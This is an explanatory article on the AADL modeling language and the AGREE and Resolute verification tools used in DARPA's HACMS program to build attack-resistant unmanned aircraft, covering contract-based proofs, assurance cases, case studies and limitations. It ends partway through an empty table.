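# AADL, AGREE and Resolute: checking system designs in DARPA's HACMS program

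## What were AADL, AGREE and Resolute meant to do in HACMS?

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard notation for describing the hardware and software of embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment) and Resolute are open-source tools that check AADL models. An engineer using AGREE writes a contract for each component, stating what the component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. AGREE tries to prove that the contracts together imply a requirement on the whole system. Resolute builds an assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company that is now Collins Aerospace, developed both tools with the University of Minnesota. Between 2012 and 2017, they used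 the tools to design unmanned aircraft that could withstand cyber-attack, as part of HACMS, a program of the US Department of Defense's research agency, DARPA.

### The program and its air team

HACMS stands for High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems. DARPA's *HACMS* program description uses "high assurance" to mean that software is functionally correct and has the safety and security properties it needs. The program aimed to achieve this with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving things about it. Security teams usually wait for an attack, then find and patch the vulnerability. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, a 2018 overview of the aircraft work, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues say they wanted to end this cycle of "patch and pray" by preventing vulnerabilities during development.

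*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the view of the people who managed the program for DARPA. They assumed an attacker who cannot touch the vehicle but knows everything about it, including the design process, the architecture and all the source code. They concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch many of them at once over a wide area. They also assumed that the hardware works correctly, which excluded a class of attacks.

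Kathleen Fisher, then the manager of HACMS, told Seffers and Ackerman in *Software Increases Unmanned Craft Survivability* that the program began in August 2012 and was planned as three 18-month phases. It finished in April 2017. One group of researchers worked on ground vehicles and another on aircraft. AGREE and Resolute were part of the aircraft group's project, SMACCM (Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models), which was an 18 million US dollar project over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* page.

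Rockwell Collins led SMACCM as prime contractor. It worked with the University of Minnesota on what the team called formal integration, which meant modeling the whole vehicle and proving properties of the model. Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, produced the flight-control software and the languages for writing it. The Trustworthy Systems group at NICTA, an Australian research organization that later became Data61, supplied the operating systems. Boeing provided the realistic test case, the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The team tried its methods first on a small quadcopter, whose software anyone could inspect, and then on Boeing's helicopter.

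### Why correct components are not enough

A proof about one component shows that its outputs will be of a certain kind if its inputs are of a certain kind. It does not prove that the neighboring components deliver such inputs, or that an engineer has connected the right neighbors. For example, an autopilot might be provably correct for speeds in meters per second, while the airspeed sensor, also provably correct, reports knots. The aircraft would then fly badly even though both proofs are valid.

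The air team's original quadcopter had a weakness of this sort. Before the researchers changed anything, DARPA had professional penetration testers attack it. Fisher and colleagues report that the testers connected to it in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands and flew it themselves. The radio link was unencrypted. Proving the radio driver free of bugs would not have stopped the attack, because a bug-free driver would still have delivered the attackers' commands.

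Wiring mistakes also occur in ordinary engineering. In *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015), Backes, Cofer and colleagues applied AGREE to a NASA flight-control design. They note that connecting two components wrongly will often make the tool return a counterexample, a concrete run in which a required property fails, even if the property looks trivial.

So the program needed a way to combine proofs, and DARPA listed this among its key technical challenges from the start. Fisher told Seffers and Ackerman that it is hard to join two high-assurance components without redoing all the assurance arguments, but that "compositionality is the only way to build large systems." Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins told Avionics Magazine (2016) that the tools trace how data moves through the vehicle and how its components interact, to prove properties of the aircraft as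 a whole.

### A small model in AADL

Engineers need an unambiguous description of an architecture before they can prove anything about it, and Cofer and colleagues chose AADL for this. SAE, which sets engineering standards for aerospace and vehicles, published the original standard, *AS5506 Architecture Analysis & Design Language (AADL)*, in 2004, and ADEPT Workshop (2024) slides list later versions from 2012, 2017 and 2022. The language has components for the application, such as threads and processes, and for the platform it runs on, such as processors, memories and buses.

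The fragment below is a simplified model of a quadcopter. The names of its software parts come from the model in *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014), but the hardware names and the timing are illustrative.

```
thread Stability_Navigation
  features
    sensors: in data port;
    motor_commands: out data port;
  properties
    Dispatch_Protocol => Periodic;
    Period => 10 ms;
end Stability_Navigation;

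thread Motor_Control
  features
    motor_commands: in data port;
end Motor_Control;

process implementation Main_Loop.Impl
  subcomponents
    SN: thread Stability_Navigation;
    MC: thread Motor_Control;
  connections
    c1: port SN.motor_commands -> MC.motor_commands;
end Main_Loop.Impl;

system implementation Quadcopter.Impl
  subcomponents
    ML:  process Main_Loop.Impl;
    CPU: processor Flight_CPU;
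    RAM: memory Flight_RAM;
  properties
    Actual_Processor_Binding => (reference (CPU)) applies to ML;
    Actual_Memory_Binding => (reference (RAM)) applies to ML;
end Quadcopter.Impl;
```

A thread is a piece of software that runs on its own schedule. Its ports are the points where data enters and leaves. Here the navigation thread receives sensor readings and sends motor commands, which the connection `c1` carries to the thread that drives the motors. Both threads are inside a process, which is AADL's term for a logical memory space. AADL calls a physical one a "memory".

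The last lines are bindings, which tie software to hardware by stating which processor a process runs on and which memory it occupies. An engineer can also bind a connection to a bus, the hardware link between devices. Bindings matter for security because if two processes share one physical memory, a fault in either could corrupt the other unless something prevents it. An engineer could not discover this risk by reading either program alone. AADL expresses bindings as properties, which are named values attached to parts of the model. Other properties give the `Period` of a thread and the name of the operating system under a process.

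AADL has no built-in notation for AGREE's contracts or Resolute's rules, but it lets tools place their own languages inside the model in blocks called annexes. *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (Cofer, Backes and colleagues, 2016) shows an AGREE annex on a toy model of a car. The contract assumes that the target speed is at least zero and below 150. It guarantees, among other things, that the actual speed changes by less than 2 from one step to the next. Because the annex is in the model, it can refer directly to the car's ports. Engineers write the models and annexes in OSATE, an open-source AADL editor from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Both tools run inside OSATE as plug-ins. With Resolute, the editor flags a reference to a missing component as soon as someone types it.

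The fragment contains no code for navigating or driving a motor because AADL treats each component as a black box, implemented separately in C or in a modeling tool such as Simulink. An AADL model records components, interfaces, connections and execution details. Gacek and colleagues report that the model of the real quadcopter software had over 7,000 lines of AADL with 35 threads, compared with more than 50,000 lines of C.

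Leaving out the components' code keeps the analysis tractable. In the worst case, a program that checks every possible behavior of a system has to cover every combination of its components' states, and ten components with a thousand states each allow 10³⁰ combinations. With contracts in place of code, the tool can analyze one layer of the design at a time and ignore everything below it. The 2016 slides compare two models of a drug infusion pump's controller. Analysis of the undivided model had run for more than an hour with 12 of 19 properties proved, while analysis of the version split into components took 4 minutes and 33 seconds. This is only one example, and it comes from the tool's own developers.

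AGREE assumes that the lowest-level components satisfy their contracts, so someone has to verify this by other means. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out that testing and code review are not exhaustive, so an error they miss can make AGREE's conclusion about the system wrong.

### Four conditions for a secure aircraft

A proof about a model is only useful if the aircraft behaves like the model. Cofer and colleagues therefore split the argument for the whole vehicle into four conditions, and the team had a technology for each:

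1. The architecture model is correct. Engineers wrote the model in AADL, used AGREE to prove how it behaves over time, and used Resolute to argue for properties that are harder to formalize.
2. The components are correct. Galois created Ivory, a programming language that produces C code without the memory errors attackers commonly exploit, and the team rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in it.
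3. The system executes as the model describes. This was the job of the operating systems, above all seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness that keeps components apart except where the design connects them.
4. The finished system corresponds to the model. A tool called Trusted Build generated the connecting code and the system configuration directly from the AADL.

AGREE and Resolute address the first condition, and their results apply to the real aircraft only if the other three also hold. For example, the model may show no path from the camera software to the flight controls, but the real aircraft could still have one unless a kernel blocks every route between them.

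The evidence for the later conditions was also weaker in places than for the first. The helicopter's flight computer had hardware that required VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. The team accepted this because a second computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of Trusted Build had no formal verification either, although the team did verify the communication code it used on seL4.

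### Where the tools came from

AGREE began in META, an earlier DARPA program on the design of complex military systems, so OSATE's feature page is not quite right to credit AGREE, along with Resolute, to the SMACCM project. Rockwell Collins worked on META with the University of Minnesota, the University of Illinois and WW Technology Group. In *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012) present AGREE as a product of that work and mention that the program gave them only 12 months.

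The META team had already used model checkers, programs that prove a property for every run of a model or find a run that breaks it, on individual software components. META was a chance to do the same for system designs. Other researchers had tried expanding every component into one large model, which scaled badly, or replacing each component with a simplified state machine, which could stop matching the real implementation. The META team instead turned the requirements that aircraft components must already have for certification into contracts. It picked AADL because the language already had ways to describe threads, processors and buses. Many companies drew their designs in SysML, so the team also built a translator between the two languages.

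The first version of AGREE stored each contract as a plain text string in an AADL property, so AADL treated the contract as ordinary text. The 2012 paper calls this "expedient but semantically shallow" and proposes an annex as the remedy.

AGREE checked a design's behavior, and its companion tool, Lute, checked the design's structure. A Lute "theorem" was a computation over the model. One theorem checked that no thread had a later deadline than the process containing it. These checks ran without help from the user, so engineers could rerun them after every change to the design.

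In a May 2012 talk, also titled *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, Cofer (2012) said possible next steps included an AADL annex and a more general way to combine evidence from several sources, perhaps an assurance case. Both existed within three years. By 2015 AGREE had its annex, and Backes and colleagues were using it under a NASA contract on a flight-control system with four redundant computers. They also had a check for realizability, which tests whether any component could satisfy a given contract.

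Resolute, by contrast, was developed in HACMS with the program's funding. Gacek and colleagues explain that they had needed to combine very different kinds of evidence, both formal and informal, to make security arguments about aircraft. For example, to argue that a drone executes only unmodified commands from its ground station, one needs to trust the encryption algorithm and know every path that a message can take to the motors. Resolute could query the structure of a model much as the older tool Lute did, but it did not immediately replace Lute, which still appears beside Resolute and AGREE in the 2016 slides.

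By 2016 there were 16 publications on uses of AGREE alone, according to Backes (2016), in *AGREE tool demonstration*. These are the main papers on the tools and the project:

- April 2012: Cofer and colleagues, *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*. Introduces AGREE and Lute and sketches a proof that AGREE's reasoning is sound.
- 2013: Whalen, Gacek and colleagues, *Your "What" Is My "How"*, in the magazine *IEEE Software*. Covers iteration and hierarchy in system design.
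- October 2014: Gacek and colleagues, *Resolute*. Introduces the language, its logic and its use on the HACMS quadcopter.
- 2015: Gacek, Katis and colleagues, *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*. Gives the method behind the realizability check.
- 2015: Backes and colleagues, *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*. Reports the NASA case study.
- March 2016: *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification*. Deals with the step from an AGREE contract to the verification of the component itself.
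- September 2017: Cofer, Backes and colleagues, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models*. The project's final report, 314 pages long.
- November 2018: Cofer and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The short overview of the whole project, in the magazine *IEEE Computer*.

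## How does AGREE prove a system requirement from component contracts?

An AGREE contract describes behavior over time. AGREE treats a component as working in steps, reading its inputs and setting its outputs at each one. The component must meet its guarantee at a step only if its assumptions have been true at every step so far, including the current one. After one input that violates an assumption, the contract no longer constrains the component, even if every later input is acceptable.

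### The proof rule

Cofer and colleagues stated the rule behind AGREE in their 2012 paper. They used temporal logic, a notation for facts that change over time, with three operators:

- G(f), "globally": f is true at every step from the present one onward.
- H(f), "historically": f has been true at every step from the start up to and including the present one.
- Z(f): f was true one step earlier. The first step has no predecessor, so Z(f) counts as true there.

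Let A be a component's assumption and P its guarantee (P is for "promises", since G already has a meaning). The contract is then:

```
G( H(A) ⇒ P )
```

A system S has a contract with assumption A_S and guarantee P_S, and it contains n components with their own contracts. The goal is to prove G(H(A_S) ⇒ P_S) from the components' contracts. In their 2015 paper, Backes and colleagues write the goal with the system's assumption on both sides of the arrow. This is apparently a misprint, because that formula is true of any system. Rockwell Collins' *Requirements Patterns for Formal Contracts in Architectural Analysis and Design Language (AADL)* (2017) and the 2012 paper both have the guarantee on the right.

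According to the 2012 theorem, it is enough to prove n+1 statements, or proof obligations:

```
for each component c:   G( (H(A_S) ∧ Z(H(C)) ∧ Θ_c) ⇒ A_c )
for the system:         G( (H(A_S) ∧ H(C)) ⇒ P_S )
```

Here C stands for the assumptions and guarantees of all the components, and Θ_c for the present-step assumptions and guarantees of the components that come before c in a fixed order. So the proof of c's assumptions can use the system's assumptions through the present step, C through the previous step, and Θ_c.

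The order prevents circular reasoning. Backes and colleagues describe two components, here called V and W, that each assume a positive input and guarantee a positive output. If each one's output is the other's input, and a proof could use both guarantees at the same step, each assumption would follow from the other component's guarantee and nothing else would support either. When W comes first in the order, V may use W's guarantee at the present step, but W may use V's only from the step before. If the connection from V to W is instantaneous, W's obligation fails, as it should, because a positive value one step ago does not make the present value positive. If the connection delays values by one step and starts from a positive value, both obligations hold.

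The proof of the theorem is by induction over time. Suppose that all the contracts have held up to step t−1 and that the system's assumptions hold through step t. The obligation for the first component in the order uses only these facts, so its assumption holds at step t. Its assumption has therefore held at every step through t, so its contract implies its guarantee at step t. The obligation for the second component can also use the first component's assumption and guarantee at step t, and so on through the order. The last obligation then implies the system's guarantee at step t. The same argument works for the first step, where Z(H(C)) is trivially true.

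If the connections contain no cycle, AGREE works out the order from the flow of data. For cycles in the 2012 version, the user chose the order if the proof needed one. The paper's example was a flight control system whose left and right guidance units exchange data. The proof needed no same-step facts between the two units, and the model checker took about five seconds to check that layer of the design.

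### A worked example

The 2016 slides by Cofer and colleagues apply the rule to a toy system with three components, A, B and C. *AGREE Users Guide* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2013) gives the same system as AADL code, which shows how the components are connected. The system's input goes to A. A's output goes to B and C, B's output goes to C, and C's output is the system's output. All the connections are immediate, with no delay.

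| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | input < 20 | output < 2 × input |
| B | input < 20 | output < input + 15 |
| C | none | output = first input + second input |
| Whole system | input < 10 | output < 50 |

Three components give four obligations. If all values are integers, they work out as follows:

1. A's assumption: the system's input is at most 9, which is below 20.
2. B's assumption: A's output is below 2 × 9 = 18, so it is at most 17, which is below 20.
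3. C's assumption: there is nothing to prove.
4. The system's guarantee: B's output is below 17 + 15 = 32, so it is at most 31. C's output is then at most 17 + 31 = 48, which is below 50.

The proof succeeds for integers but fails for real numbers. With an input of 9.5, A's output may be anything below 19, such as 18. B's output may then be anything below 33, such as 32, and C adds the two to get exactly 50. The guide reports this input and output as a counterexample. The proof works for integers because an integer below 18 is at most 17, and this rounding tightens the bounds on both A's and B's outputs. For real numbers, the guide suggests assuming an input below 8. The exact limit is 8.75, because A's output is then below 17.5 and the total is below 17.5 + 32.5 = 50.

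### From the model to a proof or a counterexample

AGREE translates the AADL model and its contracts into Lustre rather than searching for proofs itself. A Lustre program is a set of equations that the computer re-evaluates at every step. `pre` gives a variable's previous value and `->` separates the first step from later ones, so `x = 0 -> pre(x) + 1` counts steps. The operator H can also be written as one short equation, `h = f -> (f and pre(h))`.

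AGREE then sends the Lustre program to a model checker of the user's choice, either JKind from Rockwell Collins or Kind 2 from the University of Iowa. Both use k-induction. The checker first confirms that the property holds for the first k steps of every run. It then tries to show that any k consecutive steps satisfying the property are always followed by another step that satisfies it. If both checks succeed, the property always holds. The checks are handled by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas involving arithmetic can be true. This lets the tool reason about integers and real numbers without listing their values.

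AGREE shows the results in the AADL editor. If a property fails, the engineer can view the counterexample as text or as a spreadsheet with one column per step. The real system may never behave as the counterexample shows. In the toy system, the real component A might never output 18 for an input of 9.5, even though its contract allows it. In *Compositional Verification of a Medical Device System* (2013), Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues report that such counterexamples were sometimes very difficult to debug when they applied AGREE to the drug infusion pump. The engineer has to decide whether the design is wrong or a contract is too weak.

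The pump also shows the kind of error that the method is good at finding. One requirement was that the pump must not infuse when its drug reservoir is nearly empty. The infusion component stopped on a critical alarm, but the alarm component raised the empty-reservoir alarm only during infusion, so the pump had to start infusing before the alarm could stop it. Each component did what its designers had asked, and the team had to split the alarm component in two to fix the problem. The proof about the architecture took only 2 seconds, and nearly all of the analysis time went to checking the two components against their contracts.

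### Two aircraft designs

In HACMS, Cofer and colleagues used AGREE on the part of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird that decides who may control the helicopter. The helicopter follows STANAG 4586, a NATO protocol that lets any compliant ground station control any compliant drone. Stations request levels of control, for example to set new waypoints or operate the camera. The helicopter must ignore a command from a station without the necessary level, and may grant a level only if its current state and the permissions agreed before the mission allow it. These properties depend on what happened earlier in the flight, so they suit AGREE's contracts. The team modeled and verified them, but its overview doesn't give proof times or describe any errors.

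The NASA study by Backes and colleagues is much more detailed. For the flight control system of a simulated transport aircraft, the team modeled five types of component and wrote 32 guarantees:

| Component | Role | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flight control system | the whole system | 2 |
| Flight control computer | one of four identical computers | 9 |
| Output selection | sets the strength of actuator commands and handles failures | 9 |
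| Input selection | chooses among redundant sensor signals | 11 |
| Control laws | computes the commands | 1 |

Running on a laptop, JKind took 7 seconds to prove the whole system's contract from the contracts of the four computers. It took 115 seconds to prove the computer's contract from the contracts of its parts.

These times do not include the work of making the requirements precise, which took much of the team's effort. One original requirement was that the aircraft keep a certain handling quality after failures. No model checker can prove this, because the handling scale relies on pilots' subjective ratings. The team substituted two properties that it considered necessary for good handling: the average signal to an actuator stays within bounds, and the number of valid actuator signals never increases. The fast proof at the top level covers only these two properties, not the original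 requirement. The team also misstated the second property in English, writing that the number of *failed* units decreases, which is the opposite of the formula.

The team found errors at three stages. While formalizing the requirements, it noticed that a rule for combining four sensor signals covered spreads smaller or greater than the tolerance, but not equal to it. When the two were equal, the output could have been anything.

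Using model checking, AGREE found a counterexample showing a mismatch between a requirement and the design of the input selection component. When two redundant sensors disagreed, the requirement was to use an equivalent value from a third source, the combined GPS and inertial unit. The design instead averaged the second sensor's value with the unit's if those two agreed and the first sensor did not agree with the unit.

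The third error was a contradiction in the output selection component. One requirement set the gain, the factor that multiplies an actuator command, to 0 if the command had failed. Another set it to 1 if the computer's data link to the other computers had failed. If both failures occurred, the gain had to be 0 and 1 at once. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalized them had noticed the conflict. The solution was to give the first requirement precedence.

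### Contracts that no component can meet

AGREE found the gain conflict with its realizability check, which tests whether some component could satisfy a contract for every allowed sequence of inputs. An earlier check tested only for consistency, which is whether the guarantees could all be true together in some situation. Backes and colleagues explain the difference with a component that takes an integer and must output exactly half of it as an integer. This contract is consistent because an input of 2 allows an output of 1, but it is not realizable because an input of 3 allows no output.

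An unrealizable leaf contract can make the proof of the whole system worthless, because AGREE assumes the contract is true and anything follows from a contradiction. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* describes how the developers learned this from a class exercise. Six teams of graduate students specified the software of a microwave oven and used AGREE to prove three safety requirements. All six proofs succeeded, but only one team had written component requirements that anyone could implement. Another team required the remaining cooking time to fall whenever the oven was cooking and to stay the same whenever the keypad was enabled and nobody was pressing a button, even though both conditions could apply at once.

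The realizability check is based on the idea of a viable state, from which a component can keep responding forever:

```
Viable(s) = ∀i. A(s,i) ⇒ ∃s′. G(s,i,s′) ∧ Viable(s′)
```

In this formula, G is the guarantee, not the temporal operator. For a state s to be viable, every input i that the assumption allows in s must have a next state s′ that satisfies the guarantee and is also viable. A contract is realizable if at least one permitted starting state is viable. *Machine-Checked Proofs For Realizability Checking Algorithms* (2015) gives computer-checked proofs of the theory behind the realizability check.

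An exact check was too demanding for the solvers of the time, so the developers used a simplified one that can wrongly report a contract as unrealizable. For example, a contract might let a component move from any number except 0 to any number, but allow no move from 0. A component that always stays at 1 satisfies this contract, but the simplified check rejects it because the contract also allows a move to 0, where the component would be stuck. The developers confirmed every "unrealizable" result in their case studies by hand and found no false alarms. However, the check timed out on two of the students' components.

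*Validity-Guided Synthesis of Reactive Systems from Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Katis, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2017) removed the false alarms with an algorithm called JSyn-VG. The algorithm starts with all states and repeatedly discards those in which some allowed input leaves no safe response. If the set stops shrinking and still includes a permitted starting state, the contract is realizable, and the algorithm also generates an implementation. If the result is "unrealizable", no implementation exists. JSyn-VG was faster than the older synthesis method on every model the older method could handle, and it also solved models the older method could not. *Synthesis of Infinite-State Systems with Random Behavior* (2020) builds on the same algorithm.

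### Limits and the developers' replies

A realizable contract can still have a faulty implementation, which AGREE would not detect. The developers therefore automated part of the separate checking of components. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* presents a tool that turns an AGREE contract into an observer, a block in the modeling tool Simulink whose output is true as long as the component meets its contract. A model checker for Simulink then searches for a run in which the output becomes false. On an aircraft braking unit, this exposed two kinds of mistakes that a manual review had missed, one of them in the behavior at the first step. On the infusion pump, some properties remained undecided after 20 minutes. The tool also works only for components modeled in Simulink, so components written in other languages, including the C that Ivory produces, need testing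 or another form of verification.

A result proved in AGREE may also not hold for the software, because the two represent numbers differently. AGREE's integers have no maximum size and its real numbers are exact, while software uses fixed-size integers and rounded floating-point numbers. Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that this difference can make the analysis unsound for programs that use floating-point arithmetic.

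A more serious limit is that AGREE assumes by default that all components step together on one clock. The designers of NASA's system considered this reasonable for their design, but many systems have components on separate clocks. Cofer and colleagues warned in 2012 that a successful proof does not ensure that such systems are correct. Rockwell Collins wrote in 2017 that the assumption can keep engineers from discovering serious vulnerabilities and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events).

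The developers first gave each component its own clock and limited how often one clock can tick between ticks of another. This was safe but could be very pessimistic. For example, suppose ten components read the same input, and each runs every 10 milliseconds with up to 1 millisecond of variation. An engineer counting ticks would conclude that the input must stay constant for 110 milliseconds for all of them to see it, when 11 milliseconds is enough.

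They then added patterns for stating real-time requirements, with mixed results. For a wheel braking system, proof time fell from about 8 minutes to less than 2 minutes for the top level and less than 2 minutes for each channel. These faster proofs required the engineers to find intermediate facts by hand for the model checker to use, which they described as slow and intellectually challenging. For a system that decides which of two pilots is flying, the older method had proved every requirement in about 6 minutes. With the new patterns, the team proved only two requirements, one of which took more than an hour.

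Backes and colleagues acknowledge that when an implementation failed a requirement, the team often amended the requirement. This happened with the mismatched sensors, where NASA's experts judged that the design was right. They may well have been right, but the later proof shows only that the design meets the amended requirement, and the claim that this requirement is safe rests on the experts' judgment. Backes and colleagues attribute the frequent amendments to the informal wording of the original requirements. They recommend writing precise requirements from the start and leaving out the details of lower-level components.

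## How did Resolute help trace a security requirement to the software that flew?

One security requirement for the HACMS aircraft was that they execute only unmodified commands from the ground station. The team could not establish this with AGREE alone, so they used Resolute to build the argument and used other tools to make the finished software match it.

The requirement has deliberate limits. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorized operator may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. An attacker who steals the operator's identity can therefore do the same, and the team saw no straightforward defense. The requirement also does not guarantee that commands will arrive, because anyone can jam a radio link or flood the receiver with messages. A separate requirement covered what the aircraft should do if it loses the link.

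### Why the requirement needs an assurance case

An attack on an unsecured version of the quadcopter shows how the requirement can fail even if the encryption is sound. In *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, McKenna (2017) reports Darren Cofer's account. The attackers used an unprotected Wi-Fi link to break into the camera software, which ran on Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. A memory-protection flaw then let them reach and overwrite the encryption keys. They could then replace the ground station with their own and fly the aircraft without breaking the encryption algorithm.

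An argument for the requirement therefore has to cover the encryption, the route that commands take through the software, and the protection of keys and commands in memory. Experts judge the encryption, the AADL model shows the route, and the proof of the seL4 kernel supports the claim about memory protection.

In an assurance case, engineers split the main claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with concrete evidence, such as a test result or a proof. They often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has symbols for claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. If they draw it by hand, a later design change can invalidate the argument without anyone noticing. Resolute generates the argument from the AADL model, so engineers can regenerate it after every change.

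### Claims, rules and computations

A claim in Resolute is a statement about parts of the model, such as "the memory of process p is protected from other processes". A rule gives conditions that are enough to establish a claim. Gacek and colleagues give two rules for memory protection, shown here with different variable names:

```
memory_protected(p : process) <=
  (property_lookup(p, OS) = "seL4")

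memory_protected(p : process) <=
  forall (m : memory). bound(p, m) =>
    forall (other : process). bound(other, m) =>
      memory_safe_process(other)
```

The arrow `<=` means "is true if", and either rule is enough on its own to show that a process is protected. The first rule applies if seL4 is the process's operating system in the model. The second applies if every process in the same physical memory is memory-safe, so that none of them can write where it should not. If three processes share the memory, the argument needs three supporting claims.

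Resolute checks the first rule by looking up a name in the model. It does not examine the proof of seL4, so the engineer who writes the rule has to know that the proof exists and covers memory protection.

The function `bound` checks whether software is assigned to a piece of hardware. It is a computation rather than a claim, so Resolute calculates the answer from the model, and "false" means the software is not assigned there. Engineers can define their own computations, for example to add up the message delays of all the threads in a process. They can also call an outside tool, such as a scheduling analysis, which runs each time Resolute needs the result.

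If Resolute cannot prove a claim, the claim may still be true. For example, a process might run on another operating system that protects memory, but Resolute cannot prove that the process is memory-protected if nobody has written a rule for that system. Engineers therefore cannot use the negation of a claim, such as "p is *not* memory-protected", in an argument. If they could, missing evidence would count as evidence of a fault, and adding a valid rule later could overturn conclusions already proved. An engineer who wants to argue that a violation has occurred must define a separate claim, such as `memory_violated`, with its own rules. Computations can be negated, so Resolute does not allow them to contain claims.

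### Tracing commands back to Decrypt

In the quadcopter, a component called Decrypt handles encrypted messages from the ground station. Two rules, again with different names and shorter text, trace messages back to it:

```
only_receive_decrypt(comp : component) <=
  ** comp " receives only decrypted messages" **
  forall (link : connection).
    (parent(destination(link)) = comp) =>
      is_sensor_data(link) or only_receive_decrypt_connection(link)

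only_receive_decrypt_connection(link : connection) <=
  ** link " carries only decrypted messages" **
  let sender : component = parent(source(link));
  unalterable_connection(link) and
    (is_decrypt(sender) or only_receive_decrypt(sender))
```

The first rule requires every connection into a component to carry either sensor data or only decrypted messages. The second rule applies to a single connection. It requires that nothing can alter the connection's messages and that the sender is either Decrypt or a component that receives only decrypted messages. Because each rule refers to the other, applying them checks the model backward, one connection at a time.

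An engineer starts the analysis by adding a `prove` statement to a component. In the quadcopter model, one such statement contains the claim that the motor controller receives commands only from the ground station. Resolute looks for a rule that would establish the claim, then tries to prove that rule's conditions in the same way. It can check a "for all" condition case by case because a model has a finite number of components and connections. A branch of the proof is finished when a computation returns "true".

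Suppose that the motor controller receives messages only from a navigation component, which receives messages from Decrypt and from the sensors. Resolute would build this argument:

```
Motor controller receives only decrypted messages
  Link from navigation carries only decrypted messages
    Nothing can alter the link
    Navigation receives only decrypted messages
      Link from sensors carries sensor data
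      Link from Decrypt carries only decrypted messages
        Nothing can alter the link
        The sender is Decrypt
```

This tree is both the proof and the assurance case. Resolute takes the text of each claim from its rule and fills in the component names. In the editor, an engineer can click on a claim to see its rule or the components named in it.

Gacek and colleagues also ran the analysis on a version of the AADL model with a safety controller whose messages could reach the aircraft without going through Decrypt. The claims and rules were the same as in the successful case, but this time the assurance case failed, and Resolute marked the failed claims with exclamation marks. An engineer who added such a bypass late in a project, perhaps for a good reason, would find out that it broke the security argument.

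The team first wrote its rules for a simplified model. The full model had seven times as many software components, but very few rules had to change. The main problem was that data in the full model could flow in a cycle. If navigation and another component send each other data, the claim about each depends on the claim about the other, so the search never ends.

The team's new rules computed the set of components that a message could reach before passing through Decrypt. This works with cycles because each component only has to be added once. The team then used the rules to argue that the set was complete and that no component in it had access to the motor controller.

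### Who checks the rules?

The main objection to Resolute is that it checks an argument only against rules its users wrote. If a rule is wrong, Resolute can generate a well-formed but worthless assurance case.

The rules for Decrypt show how this could happen. A component with no incoming connections satisfies the first rule because there are no connections to check. The rules would accept a component that generated its own commands if nothing could alter its outgoing messages. The second rule also assumes that a component receiving only decrypted messages will send only legitimate ones, which is true only if its code is correct.

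A rule can even require no evidence. Collins Aerospace's *Cyber Resilient Architectural Patterns* (2019) includes a rule for the claim that a connection lets only well-formed data through. The rule's only condition is `true`, so Resolute will prove the claim for any connection. Such a rule may stand for work that someone has done elsewhere, but Resolute cannot check whether they have done it.

Gacek and colleagues accept the objection. They write that Resolute cannot determine whether a user's rules are valid, and that judging whether an assurance case is acceptable still depends on traditional methods such as expert review. Resolute adds a way to keep the argument consistent with the design. This is useful because a few rules can generate a large assurance case, so reviewers can concentrate on the rules. However, reviewers also need to know the assumptions behind a rule, and the 2014 version,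 unlike Goal Structuring Notation, had no specific place to record them.

### From the model to the aircraft

Even with good rules, a Resolute argument applies only to the model. The team relied on Ivory, seL4 and Trusted Build to make the real aircraft match that model.

Ivory prevents memory errors by leaving out pointer arithmetic, null pointers and dynamic memory allocation, and by giving arrays fixed lengths. The team used it for the quadcopter's flight software and for critical control and communication functions on the Little Bird.

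Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that, without further verification, Ivory gives assurance that code is robust and will not crash, but not high assurance that it is functionally correct. A navigation component written in Ivory could still send a wrong command because of a mistake in its logic.

Both aircraft had a flight computer and a separate mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The mission computers ran seL4. A program on seL4 can use an object only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. The kernel's developers proved that a program can never gain authority or change data unless the system's access policy allows it. The unsecured quadcopter lacked this property when attackers went from the camera to the encryption keys. The proofs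 do not cover timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long its actions take.

The kernel enforces whatever policy it receives, so a configuration mistake could still connect the camera to the flight controls. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, far too many to set up reliably by hand. Trusted Build therefore generated the configuration, including scheduling information, from the AADL model.

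The VxWorks system on the Little Bird's flight computer and most of Trusted Build had no formal proof. The proof that seL4 systems start in the right configuration covered a precise model of the startup program, but not its code. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the high-level security analysis and the proofs about seL4 was still informal.

The team had strong proofs for only some of the links between the requirement and the code that flew. It relied on code generation, careful engineering and testing for the rest.

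### Attacks on the two aircraft

DARPA's red team tested the result with access to the source code and design documents. Its members came from Draper Laboratory, the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University. By February 2013, they had taken control of all the program's original research vehicles, according to Trustworthy Systems. The original Little Bird lasted less than an hour against them. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

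The team then replaced the software in three phases:

| Phase | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
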